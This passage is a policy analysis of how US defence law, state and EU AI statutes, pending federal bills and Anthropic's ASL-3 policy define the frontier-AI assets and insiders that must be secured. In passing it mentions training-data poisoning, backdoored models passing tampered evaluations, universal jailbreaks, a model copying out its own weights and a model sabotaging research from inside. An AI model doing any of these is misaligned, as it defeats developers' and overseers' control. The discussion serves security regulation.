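- *Bind suppliers.* Require any company that writes or stores the restricted data to meet the same duties and report breaches promptly.

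The second duty addresses insiders such as the ByteDance intern, if the company's allegations are true, but it can't stop poisoned data that arrives from outside. Records help against outside poisoning only after someone notices a problem, and a poisoned comment on a respectable website may have an ordinary record. Banerjee and Aarne recommend government-led exercises in which private security companies try to poison frontier models. A rule could require a similar but smaller test, in which the developer plants marked, harmless documents in its own incoming data and counts how many reach the final training set.

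## Defence contracts: the wide asset list in a US law of December 2025

The phrase "data used in the development" of a model comes from Section 1513 of the US National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025. Congress passes an NDAA every year to set policy for the armed forces. Section 1513 requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the AI systems that the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) acquires. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The framework must cover both physical security and cybersecurity, and the secretary must change the department's purchasing rules, or take similar action, so that contractors have to follow it.

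### What the definition includes

The definition starts with any AI or machine learning system that the department acquires and adds "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying it. It gives five examples:

- source code
- the numerical parameters of the trained system, including model weights
- details of the methods and algorithms used to develop it
- data used in its development
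- software used to evaluate its trustworthiness

The law covers methods and algorithms, which were missing from the 2023 list. Its wording is even broader than RAND's term "algorithmic insights", because it includes any method used to develop the system, whether or not the method is new or valuable. The law also covers evaluation software, which the 2023 list left out even though buyers rely on it to decide whether a model is safe to use. An attacker could alter the tests so that a backdoored model passes, or steal them and train a model to pass.

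The list does not name compute clusters, but its five items are only examples, so "all associated components" might still cover them. A contractor could object that every example is information or software, and that a chip or a building is something the system runs on, not a component of it. Other parts of section 1513 weaken this objection. The framework must address counterfeit parts in the supply chain, and the purchasing rules must bind companies that store or host covered systems. Physical security for model weights also requires securing the room they are in. It is less clear whether the duty extends to a cooling plant, or to chip designs like those Ding took from Google.

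This list applies only to what the department acquires, so a frontier developer that sells it nothing has no duty under section 1513, however dangerous its models are. If a developer adapts its main commercial model for the department, the duty may extend well beyond the military product. The definition arguably covers the original weights, code and training data too, because they were all involved in developing the adapted system.

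A contract rule also depends on the developer and the Pentagon continuing to do business. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) mentions a February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over contract terms. If a developer gives up defence work, the law will not cover its future models, even though they will be just as attractive to thieves.

### Which companies and which people

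Section 1513 is meant to bind "covered entities", which are organisations that develop, deploy, store or host a covered system under a contract or other agreement with the department. A cloud provider that hosts a model for the department therefore has its own duties, which avoids some of the difficulty with rented clusters. But a data supplier such as Mercor works for the developer, and would have duties only if the developer's contract passed them on.

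The clause on people is narrower. It requires the framework to cover risks posed to and by "the workforce of the Department of Defense", including insider threats, but no matching clause mentions contractors' employees. The omission is odd because most people who can reach a frontier model's weights or training code work for the developer. The secretary could still regulate these employees, because the framework must cover "all relevant aspects" of security, including theft and tampering, which insiders can commit. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, expects the section to help the department prepare for insiders as well as outsiders (*Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act*, 2025). But the law doesn't specify which of a contractor's employees the rules should cover, or distinguish between technical and non-technical staff.

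### How the law limits the duties

Four provisions keep the long asset list from turning into an equally long list of duties.

The law requires security to be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risk of the system "being stolen or tampered with". Under this test, public web text in a training set would need no secrecy, though it might need protection against poisoning. The test doesn't count a developer's commercial losses. It also doesn't count disruption, which is surprising in a law for the military, since losing access to a model could harm a commander who relies on it.

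The framework must give priority to the most capable systems, those likely to interest attackers most. The strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of "national security systems", a legal category for government systems used in intelligence, military command and weapons. The secretary identifies the priority systems from risk assessments and threat reports, with no fixed threshold for computing power or revenue. Where feasible, the extra requirements should also suit all of the department's software, though they may include components specific to AI. This spares contractors a separate set of rules, but some of the best protections for weights, such as limits on outgoing data, work less well for ordinary software.

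Under the law, duties must be "narrowly tailored" to the technology each contractor handles and adjusted to its task, as far as practicable. Suppose one company trains a model for the department, another hosts it and a small firm writes the tests. The developer would guard the weights, training data and methods, the host its building and servers, and the small firm its tests and its staff's accounts. A uniform rule could make the small firm build protections for weights it never receives.

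The secretary must weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment against the benefit of reducing security risks. Below the strictest tier, the law sets no fixed minimum for protection, so a secretary who thought delay was the greater danger could set light requirements for most systems and still comply. Basumallik and colleagues think the department is likely to favour light requirements. They cite a strategy memo of 9 January 2026 in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that "speed wins" and accepted some risk of imperfectly aligned AI in order to move fast. They also describe a presidential memorandum of 5 June that gave the department 120 days to revise its buying process so that it could adopt the most advanced models quickly.

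### The certification programme underneath

Section 1513 requires the framework to extend existing frameworks where feasible, and it names the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). This programme checks whether defence contractors have the security measures their contracts require. Its three levels depend on the information a contractor handles. National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* explains that Level 1 covers non-public information that the government provides or a contractor produces for it. Level 2 covers "controlled unclassified information", such as technical drawings, and uses NIST's SP 800-171 requirements. Level 3 adds protection for some of that controlled information.

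These levels protect government information, not a company's own commercial products. If a developer trains a model at its own expense and sells it to the public, the weights will not normally count as government information, so the developer could pass a Level 2 assessment without anyone examining the servers that store them. To protect frontier models, the department would have to change what CMMC protects as well as add controls.

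CMMC's way of drawing a boundary would be easier to reuse. The department's scoping guide for Level 2 sorts a contractor's assets into five categories by how close they come to the controlled information. The last column of the table illustrates the same scheme with model weights as the protected information, which is not a department proposal.

| Category | What belongs in it | Main duty at Level 2 | Possible equivalent for model weights |
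|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled information assets | Systems that process, store or transmit the information | Meet all the Level 2 requirements | Training servers and checkpoint storage |
| Security protection assets | Systems that provide security for the assessed environment | Meet the requirements relevant to that function | Login systems and tools for resetting passwords |
| Contractor risk managed assets | Systems that could handle the information but, under company policy, are not meant to | Document them and manage the risk; an assessor may make limited checks | An engineer's laptop that may not hold weights |
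| Specialised assets | Equipment that can't be fully secured, such as test equipment and industrial controls | Document them and manage the risk | Controllers for power and cooling |
| Out-of-scope assets | Systems that can't handle the information, don't protect it and are separated from it | None, though the contractor must be able to justify the exclusion | A payroll system on a separate network |

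These categories could avoid the vague phrase "connected to" in the 2023 proposal. A password reset tool never holds the weights, but it is in scope because it controls access to them, and the requirements that apply to it relate to that function. The payroll system is out of scope as long as the company keeps it separate. The scheme also becomes stricter as the threat grows. At Level 3, assessors treat risk managed assets like the systems that hold the information, so the engineer's laptop would no longer be treated more lightly.

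Much still depends on the contractor's own inventory. The attackers who breached LastPass did so partly through an employee's home computer, the kind of machine a company could easily leave off its list. The categories also apply mainly to systems and equipment, so they do little to protect what a researcher remembers.

### What certification costs

The secretary has not yet decided on the controls under section 1513, so the nearest official cost estimates are those for CMMC. In its 2024 rule, the department estimated that a Level 2 assessment by an outside assessor, with the related paperwork over three years, would cost about $105,000 for a small company and $118,000 for a larger one. The estimate excluded the cost of the Level 2 controls because contractors already had to have them. The department estimated that the extra controls at Level 3 would cost a larger company about $21 million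 at the start and $4 million a year afterwards.

A frontier developer could easily afford these sums, though they don't include the cost of slower research. They would be a much greater burden for a small firm that writes evaluation software, which is a practical reason for the tailoring provision. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) gives an estimated cost of over $7 billion for small businesses as a group.

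The department suspended the next stage of CMMC on 13 July 2026 and has stopped requiring the independent certificates. Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* describes the planned stages. In Phase 1, which continues, contractors assess themselves at Levels 1 and 2. Phase 2 would have expanded the use of outside assessors at Level 2 from 10 November, and Phase 3 would have added government assessors at Level 3. Contractors must still apply the controls and report cyber incidents, and the department can still carry out some assessments itself.

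The department said the cost of certification had discouraged innovative companies from defence work, according to National Law Review's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026). It asked industry for comments and received more than 1,100 responses. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that over half of the respondents supported the pause. Most of them were contractors that would have had to pay for certification, so their support is weak evidence about whether the certificates improved security.

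A survey in MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* suggests that many contractors still want certificates. About 78% of respondents were continuing towards certification or already had a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor, while 22% had delayed or significantly slowed their efforts. The survey came from Redspin, which has its own CMMC assessors and therefore an interest in demand for certificates.

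The pause affects section 1513 because the law builds on CMMC, and the department has stopped requiring CMMC's most demanding inspections. Self-assessment is a weak check on controls that exist but don't work, such as Google's monitoring in the Ding case. If the department wants to save money, it could keep independent testing for the few contractors with the most capable models and let the rest assess themselves, which would fit the law's emphasis on proportion.

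The department made the pause formal on 3 September. In late October its reform task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

### Progress since June 2026

Section 1513 required the department to update the congressional defence committees by 16 June 2026. *Binders won’t stop bullets*, an opinion piece published in the Washington Examiner after that date, argued that the important question was now what the department's framework would do, not whether the department would report. Neither the update nor a finished framework appears to be public. This is weak evidence of delay, since the law doesn't require the department to publish the update.

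Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out that the law also sets no deadline for the framework or the new purchasing rules. The law firm notes that CMMC began with a provision in the defence act for fiscal year 2020 and took years to come into effect. Section 1513 instructs the secretary but puts no new duty on a contractor until the department changes its purchasing rules or takes similar action.

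A neighbouring provision, section 1512, requires a security policy for all AI systems the department itself uses, and a report to Congress by 31 August 2026. Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* lists what the report must contain, including current practices, gaps and recommendations for further legal powers. The findings could help the secretary decide what contractors should do, but of the two provisions, only section 1513 can cover a developer's training data and source code.

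The defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would add to these provisions. The House of Representatives passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that it would create a programme to identify, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. According to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, the House bill would set up a framework for deploying AI models faster. The Senate committee's version calls for a department-wide system for using AI agents. None of the three measures concerns which of a contractor's assets need protection.

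Their future is uncertain. The Senate failed to open debate on its own version in July, in a 50–46 vote. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final bill, and that disputes over total spending and military action against Iran stood in the way.

### What S. 4656 would make contractors report

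A separate Senate bill would require frontier developers with defence contracts to report security incidents. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), on 2 June, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. It would apply to companies that develop or provide a frontier model under a contract with the department, and the secretary would designate which models count. Contractors would have 72 hours after discovery to report:

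- theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them, credible evidence of attempts, and any attempt by a model to copy out weights on its own
- attempts by a foreign adversary, or someone acting for one, to get sensitive information, systems or intellectual property, including through insiders
- a compromise of the supply chain that could affect the model supplied to the department
- poisoning or unauthorised alteration of training data, checkpoints, safety filters, system prompts, or monitoring and evaluation systems

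They would have seven days to report a material vulnerability or failure of access controls, or worrying model behaviour they had not already disclosed. The secretary could add other incidents, but the bill sets no deadline for reporting those.

The bill is broader than section 1513 in one important respect, because its reporting clause covers incidents involving any AI model or system that the contractor develops, trains, hosts or provides, whether or not the department has acquired it. The exception is the supply-chain item, which covers only what the contractor provides to the department. That item mentions availability, so it could cover some disruptions that the proportion test in section 1513 leaves out. A breach like Mercor's would probably be reportable if the stolen data came from work on the department's model.

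Know-how is covered more narrowly. Theft of model weights would have to be reported whoever was responsible, but theft of other intellectual property would have to be reported only if a foreign adversary was behind it or the incident fitted another item. Google might have struggled to apply this test to Ding. When it found his uploads, it could not have known whether he was working for a foreign government, and the court was still considering that question more than two years later. A developer with 72 hours to report needs a test based on what was taken.

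The poisoning item, by contrast, is too broad. Read literally, it would require a report whenever a developer found a poisoned web page in its training data, even if a filter had removed the page before training. A vulnerability would have to be material to require a report, but the poisoning item has no such condition. The bill would give the secretary 90 days after enactment to issue guidance on which incidents are serious enough to report, and it would be sensible for that guidance to set a minimum size or effect for poisoning.

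A wide asset list is easier to justify for reporting than for protection. Under S. 4656, a developer would have to report known tampering with a public dataset, but would not have to encrypt the dataset or vet everyone who opened it. However, the reporting deadlines run from discovery and the reporting section requires no monitoring, so a developer with poor logs would have fewer incidents to report than one with good logs, even if attackers had taken more from it.

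## Civil law: California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

Section 1513 affects only companies that work for the Pentagon. Three US states and the European Union have passed laws that bind frontier developers whoever their customers are, but these laws name fewer assets than Section 1513 does. The state laws name only model weights, and they require a developer to publish and follow a plan for protecting them. The EU law requires the developer to protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

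### One clause in three states

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework", a set of written procedures for managing catastrophic risks. One of the ten subjects the framework must cover is securing "unreleased model weights" against "unauthorized modification or transfer" by "internal or external parties".

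New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 repeat this clause word for word. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws share one regulatory template. They differ mainly in timing, reporting and outside checks (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The table adds the EU's AI Act for comparison.

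| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must be secured | Unreleased model weights | Unreleased model weights | Unreleased model weights | The model and its physical infrastructure |
| Who has the duty | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
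| Kind of duty | Publish and follow a plan describing how the developer "approaches" security | Publish and follow a plan describing "in detail" how it "handles" security | Same as California | Ensure adequate protection |
| Start of the duty | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, with fines possible a year later |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes, every year | No |
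| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The revenue test exempts small companies, but it also exempts a well-funded laboratory with little revenue, even if its model is as dangerous as any competitor's. Such a laboratory must still publish a short report when it launches a model, but the report doesn't have to mention security.

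Cloud providers are outside the state laws too, unless they train frontier models themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only hosts or deploys someone else's model is not a frontier developer under New York's act. So when a developer rents a compute cluster, the company that controls the building and the management network has no duty under the act.

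From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine who is covered. The review does not include the list of assets that developers must protect, so the state has no routine for revising that list.

### A duty to follow one's own plan

None of the three states sets a minimum level of security. A developer breaks the law if it publishes no plan, publishes one that omits a required subject, or fails to do what the plan promises. Developers therefore have a reason to word their promises cautiously. Suppose one company promises that two people will approve every export of model weights, and another promises "appropriate safeguards". If an engineer at each company exports the weights without anyone else's approval, the first company has clearly broken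 its promise, while the second can argue that it has not.

A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 called it "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The governor had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in the previous session. Transparency works less well for security than for most subjects, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help an attacker. All three laws let a developer redact its framework to protect its cybersecurity. The developer must describe and justify what it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Readers of the redacted version may still be unable to tell whether the plan is strong.

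New York reduces the problem a little by requiring detail. All three states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer implements its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that claimed to have two-person approval but did not would be at risk on both counts.

Illinois goes furthest by requiring an annual audit. The auditor can read the unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls, including how its employees and contractors carry out the framework. But the audit mainly checks whether the developer complied with the law, which is easy for a developer with a modest framework. Auditors also become insiders, since they see sensitive material. Illinois lets the developer confine them to its premises and restrict note-taking and copying.

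The Illinois law, as enacted, requires developers to have a framework from January 2028. Some readers have taken it to be stricter, including Nee, whose *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* says it requires developers to adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access from January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that the law takes effect in 2027 but that some duties, including the audit, start a year later. New York's version is final and starts in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

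The duty to report incidents is also narrow. In all three states, unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and studied them without hurting anyone, the theft would not be reportable under that item. If someone was hurt later, the thief might already have had the model for a year. S. 4656, the reporting bill for defence contractors, has no such condition.

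The security clause mentions staff only as "internal parties". The states don't require background checks or security training, and they don't distinguish engineers from other employees. California's most specific provision on staff protects whistleblowers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. That group might include a security engineer but would rarely include a recruiter or receptionist. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

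### What "unreleased" means

Customers use most frontier models through a website, an app or a programming interface, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The state clause covers a developer's most widely used products only if such weights count as "unreleased", a word that none of the three laws defines.

"Release" could be read to mean launch. All three laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, copying, modification or combination with other software, so a model offered through an interface has been deployed. The report a developer publishes when it deploys a model must give the model's "release date". A model with a release date has presumably been released, and one could argue that its weights have been too.

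The other reading is that weights are released only when the developer gives them out. The two readings lead to different results:

| Situation | If release means launch | If release means publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model used only by the developer's staff | Covered | Covered |
| Model served to customers through an interface | Not covered | Covered |
| Weights installed on one customer's servers under a confidential licence | Not covered | Probably covered |
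| Weights published for anyone to download | Not covered | Not covered |
| Unpublished checkpoint of a published model | Covered | Covered |

Reading "unreleased" as "unpublished" is more convincing. The legislatures had already defined "deploy" and could have written "undeployed models" if they had meant that. The clause also applies "unreleased" to the weights, whereas a release date applies to the model. A ban on unauthorised transfer is still useful after a model launches through an interface, because the weights remain secret until anyone can download them.

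The purpose of the laws also suggests that protection should continue after launch. The laws define catastrophic risk to include risks from a developer's storage and use of a model. If protection ended at launch, it would last only for the weeks or months between training and sale, and would stop just as the developer began copying the weights to many more servers. California's act also states that courts should interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes the duty as cybersecurity "to prevent model theft", which can happen long after launch.

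This argument depends on an undefined word, and a developer accused of neglecting a launched model could reasonably argue the opposite. A legislature could remove the doubt by covering all weights that the developer has not made publicly available for download. Until then, a developer can use that wording in its own framework, which would bind it to the broader reading.

### The European duty to be secure

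Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to affect the EU market or public safety on a large scale. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses systemic risk, and it has no revenue test. Providers must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, so a company that follows its own security plan can still break the law if the plan is inadequate.

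The duty does not specify any asset within "the model". A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the act, suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets, and controlling digital and physical access. Recitals guide interpretation but impose no duties. Even so, the EU text gives a regulator more reason to ask about algorithms and data than the American clause does.

"Physical infrastructure" is broad enough to cover both the cluster that trained a model and the servers that run it, so the EU law avoids the gap in the 2023 proposal. But the duty falls on the company that provides the model. If that company rents its servers, it remains responsible for their protection but has to obtain it from a cloud provider that Article 55 doesn't bind. The article also doesn't specify whether adequate *cybersecurity* for a building includes defending it against drones or loss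 of cooling.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, makes the vague term "adequate" more specific. Companies may sign the code to help show that they comply with the act. Under its Safety and Security chapter, signatories must set a security goal naming the attackers their defences are meant to withstand. The goal must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. That is close to the threat at RAND's SL3, though signatories must also consider other attackers they expect as their models improve.

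The chapter's detailed measures centre on model weights, called "parameters" in the text. A signatory should keep a register of every place it stores them, encrypt them in storage and in transit, limit which people and programs can access them, and review that access at least every six months. A signatory may use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

For staff, the chapter calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased parameters or to the systems that manage that access. This is far more precise than "connected to" in the 2023 proposal. It clearly covers an administrator who never opens the weights but can grant others access, and probably excludes a recruiter with an ordinary account. The chapter also calls for training on recognising insider threats and for checks of training data for signs of tampering. It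 has much less on keeping research methods secret.

Unlike the American laws, the code exempts signatories from applying the security commitment to a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. The exemption makes sense if the only harm is misuse of the model, since a thief would gain little that isn't already available. It makes less sense for tampering, because a backdoor in a mediocre model can still harm customers. For other models, protection lasts until the developer publishes or securely deletes the parameters, so a model offered only through an interface stays covered. American legislators could borrow the wording on how long protection lasts.

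Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can require a provider to hand over documents and information, which could include its security goal and access records. It can also evaluate a model itself. These powers matter more in Europe than they would in the states, because the Commission can judge whether the protection is adequate, not just whether it matches what the provider promised.

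### What the federal bills would require

Most federal proposals in the United States focus on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Testing can show that a model would be harmful if malicious people obtained it, but it does not prevent them from obtaining it.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, goes furthest on security. It copies the state template but describes the model weights as "nonpublic" instead of "unreleased". It also lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a change in how a developer deploys a model. This wording distinguishes releasing weights from deploying a model, which gives some support to the broader reading of the state laws.

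It would change the duty in four other ways:

- *Minimum requirements.* A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, covering each required subject, including security. A developer could no longer satisfy the law with any plan it liked.
- *Adequacy.* The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess whether their framework and precautions reduce catastrophic risk enough. It would report at least every six months.
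- *Incidents.* A developer would have to report unauthorised access to model weights within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt.
- *Penalties.* The maximum would be $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately.

The bill would also measure a company's size differently, defining a "large" developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. That would cover many laboratories that spend heavily before they earn much, but not those with almost no sales. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so if dangerous models became cheaper to train, the law would gradually miss more of them.

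The bill has no separate duty for training data, algorithmic insights or compute clusters, and it mentions employees and contractors mainly as people whose compliance an auditor checks. The Under Secretary could cover some of these through the minimum requirements, because a serious standard for weights has to cover the systems and staff with access to the weights. Rules for an unpublished training method would be harder to justify on that basis.

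As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those it would override. The bill does not mention direct rules on vetting staff or guarding data centres, so a state might still be able to pass them, though a developer would probably challenge them in court. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill to override only less stringent state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

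Despite its title, the American AI Security Act, as MeriTalk describes it, would require review of models rather than protection of developers' assets or vetting of their staff. The bill, introduced on 10 November 2026, would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before launch. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. These reviews could make the security problem worse, because the NSA would receive information about training and safety tests that would interest a spy.

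Anthropic's draft bill is harder to judge. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes provisions on testing, independent evaluators and court orders to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A company spokesperson said the bill reflected Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). According to Quartz (2026), that framework would require a "robust security program protecting model weights and training infrastructure". If the draft bill includes this duty, it covers one more asset than the state laws and may require companies to provide actual protection, not just a plan. It would still leave out research methods, and "training infrastructure" may not include the servers that run finished models.

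Two other proposals deal more directly with theft, but neither would require developers to do much to prevent it. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, introduced in June 2025, would have the NSA write a security guide (Office of Rep. Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation*, 2025). The U.S. House of Representatives text defines technology theft to include taking models, model weights and other components of advanced AI. PYMNTS reports that the guide would cover insider threats, network access and counterintelligence as well as weights. That list is better than any in the state laws, but the guide would only be advisory.

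Under the draft Great American AI Act, the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, would audit the security measures that protect model weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* says the draft also calls for studies on the security of weights and data centres. These studies could give legislators evidence they now lack, including how closely companies' protection matches their promises.

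Democrats will control both houses of the Congress that meets in January 2027, while the president will be a Republican. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects pressure for laws on frontier model safety and cybersecurity, but considers their scope and timing uncertain. Any bill that does not pass before then will have to be reintroduced.

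### Short lists backed by standards

A short list in a statute has advantages. RAND needed 262 controls to describe SL3, and many of them concern technology that will change before a legislature can amend a law. If the statute names the asset and a technical body writes the details, engineers can update them without a vote. Companies also benefit when several states use the same words, because one security programme can satisfy them all. Congress would find it easier to agree on "model weights" than on which research documents count as dangerous.

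A short list of protected assets can also cover more than it names, because a demanding standard for model weights has to cover the ways people could get access to them. The code's one-sentence rule on background checks covers staff in this way, without listing job titles.

But the method needs an enforceable standard. The state laws only require a developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice into its framework, so it may choose a weak standard or adopt only part of a strong one. Under the FRONTIER Act the government would set the minimum, and under Article 55 the Commission can judge what is adequate. A short list is therefore much safer under either of these than under the state laws.

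Even an enforceable standard for weights would not cover everything worth stealing from a frontier developer. The state clause concerns only the modification or transfer of weights, so it would not apply to Ding's theft at Google, the unauthorised use of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model or any theft of training data from Mercor. The ban on unauthorised modification might apply to the alleged tampering at ByteDance, because secretly altering training code also changes the weights that the run produces.

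Developers' commercial motive to guard their methods and data fills part of this gap, but not where the harm would fall mainly on others, as it would if a collection of filtered weapons material leaked or someone poisoned the training data. A short list should therefore name those assets separately, because even the strictest standard for guarding weights gives a developer no reason to secure a dataset that can't be used to reach the weights.

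## Technical staff: an insider exemption and an export order at Anthropic

The state laws require developers to secure model weights against "internal" parties, but let each developer decide which of its employees to treat as a threat. Engineers and researchers are the hardest to classify, because they need access to the protected assets and know how to use it. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard, so that it no longer promised to protect against employees who could get access to the systems that process its model weights. In June 2026, by contrast, the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person, including an Anthropic employee, could have access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, the company's most advanced models at the time.

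### The employees ASL-3 leaves out

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of safeguards in Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. The safeguards cover misuse by customers and theft of model weights. Anthropic first applied them to a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company did this as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. It could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

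The security half is meant to make the company "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists the attackers this covers: hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted attacks. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten other groups with state-level resources.

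A footnote then takes many of the internal employees back out. It divides insiders into two kinds:

- A *basic* insider has no access to systems that process model weights, either standing or temporary.
- A *sophisticated* insider has standing access to those systems or can request temporary access.

Anthropic committed to guarding against basic insiders but excluded sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state has compromised. The labels are confusing because they describe a person's access rather than skill. An expert hacker in the finance department is a basic insider, while a new engineer who is allowed to request an hour on a training server is a sophisticated one.

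This wording took effect on 14 May 2025, and Anthropic activated ASL-3 later that month. The earlier policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The table shows how the change affected the company's promise.

| Who tries to steal the weights | Before 14 May 2025 | From 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee with no access to the relevant systems, acting alone | In scope | In scope |
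| Engineer who can request temporary access and wants to sell the weights | In scope | Out of scope |
| Employee without access whom a foreign state has recruited | In scope unless "highly sophisticated" | Out of scope |
| Criminal group using an engineer's stolen password | In scope | In scope, as a criminal group |

ASL-3 is therefore weaker than RAND's SL3 on this point, despite the matching numbers. SL3 covers theft of the weights by any employee, including those with the best opportunity. The EU code of practice differs even more sharply from ASL-3, because it calls for background checks on people who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights, which is roughly the group Anthropic left out. The second *International AI Safety Report* found that other developers' public promises range from covering insiders to nothing at all.

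### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) calls the change "a minor revision". The policy's changelog gives a separate reason for each of the two dangers that trigger ASL-3.

For weapons, Anthropic's concern was that many people would gain access to a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats a model's restrictions, than through theft. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so in its view they did not add much to the risk. The other danger is a model that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic was mainly worried that such a model might itself sabotage the company's work from inside, which does not require anyone to steal the weights.

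The first reason has a weak point, which is that a single thief can give many people the model by publishing its weights. Theft is less likely when fewer people have access, but how much less likely depends on how few they are. Suppose each person with access has a one in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then about 2% a year with 200 such people and nearly 10% with 1,000.

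Critics raised this question when the new wording appeared. Anthropic had not published the share of its staff who could get access or defined "systems that process model weights". If the phrase covers every machine where an employee can work with the weights outside a locked-down interface, it could apply to a large share of the technical staff. A later dispute concerned cloud companies that run Anthropic's models. One side argued that almost nobody at those companies has permission to read the weights. The other replied that the definition depends on access to the machines, which many more people may have.

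The critics also doubted that a company could keep out organised criminals without defending against its own engineers, because a criminal who takes over an engineer's account gets the engineer's access. This seems right for digital attacks. Controls that stop a thief with a stolen account, such as requiring a second person's approval, also hinder the engineer who owns it, though less so if the engineer knows which colleague approves requests without reading them.

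Anthropic's two-party control, which under ASL-3 also requires a physical security key, still applies to the people the footnote excludes. But it does not shrink the excluded group, because anyone who can *request* temporary access counts as sophisticated. To shrink the group, Anthropic would have to limit who can make a request. The activation report also lists coercing employees to help as an attack route, and the employees worth coercing are likely to be those with access.

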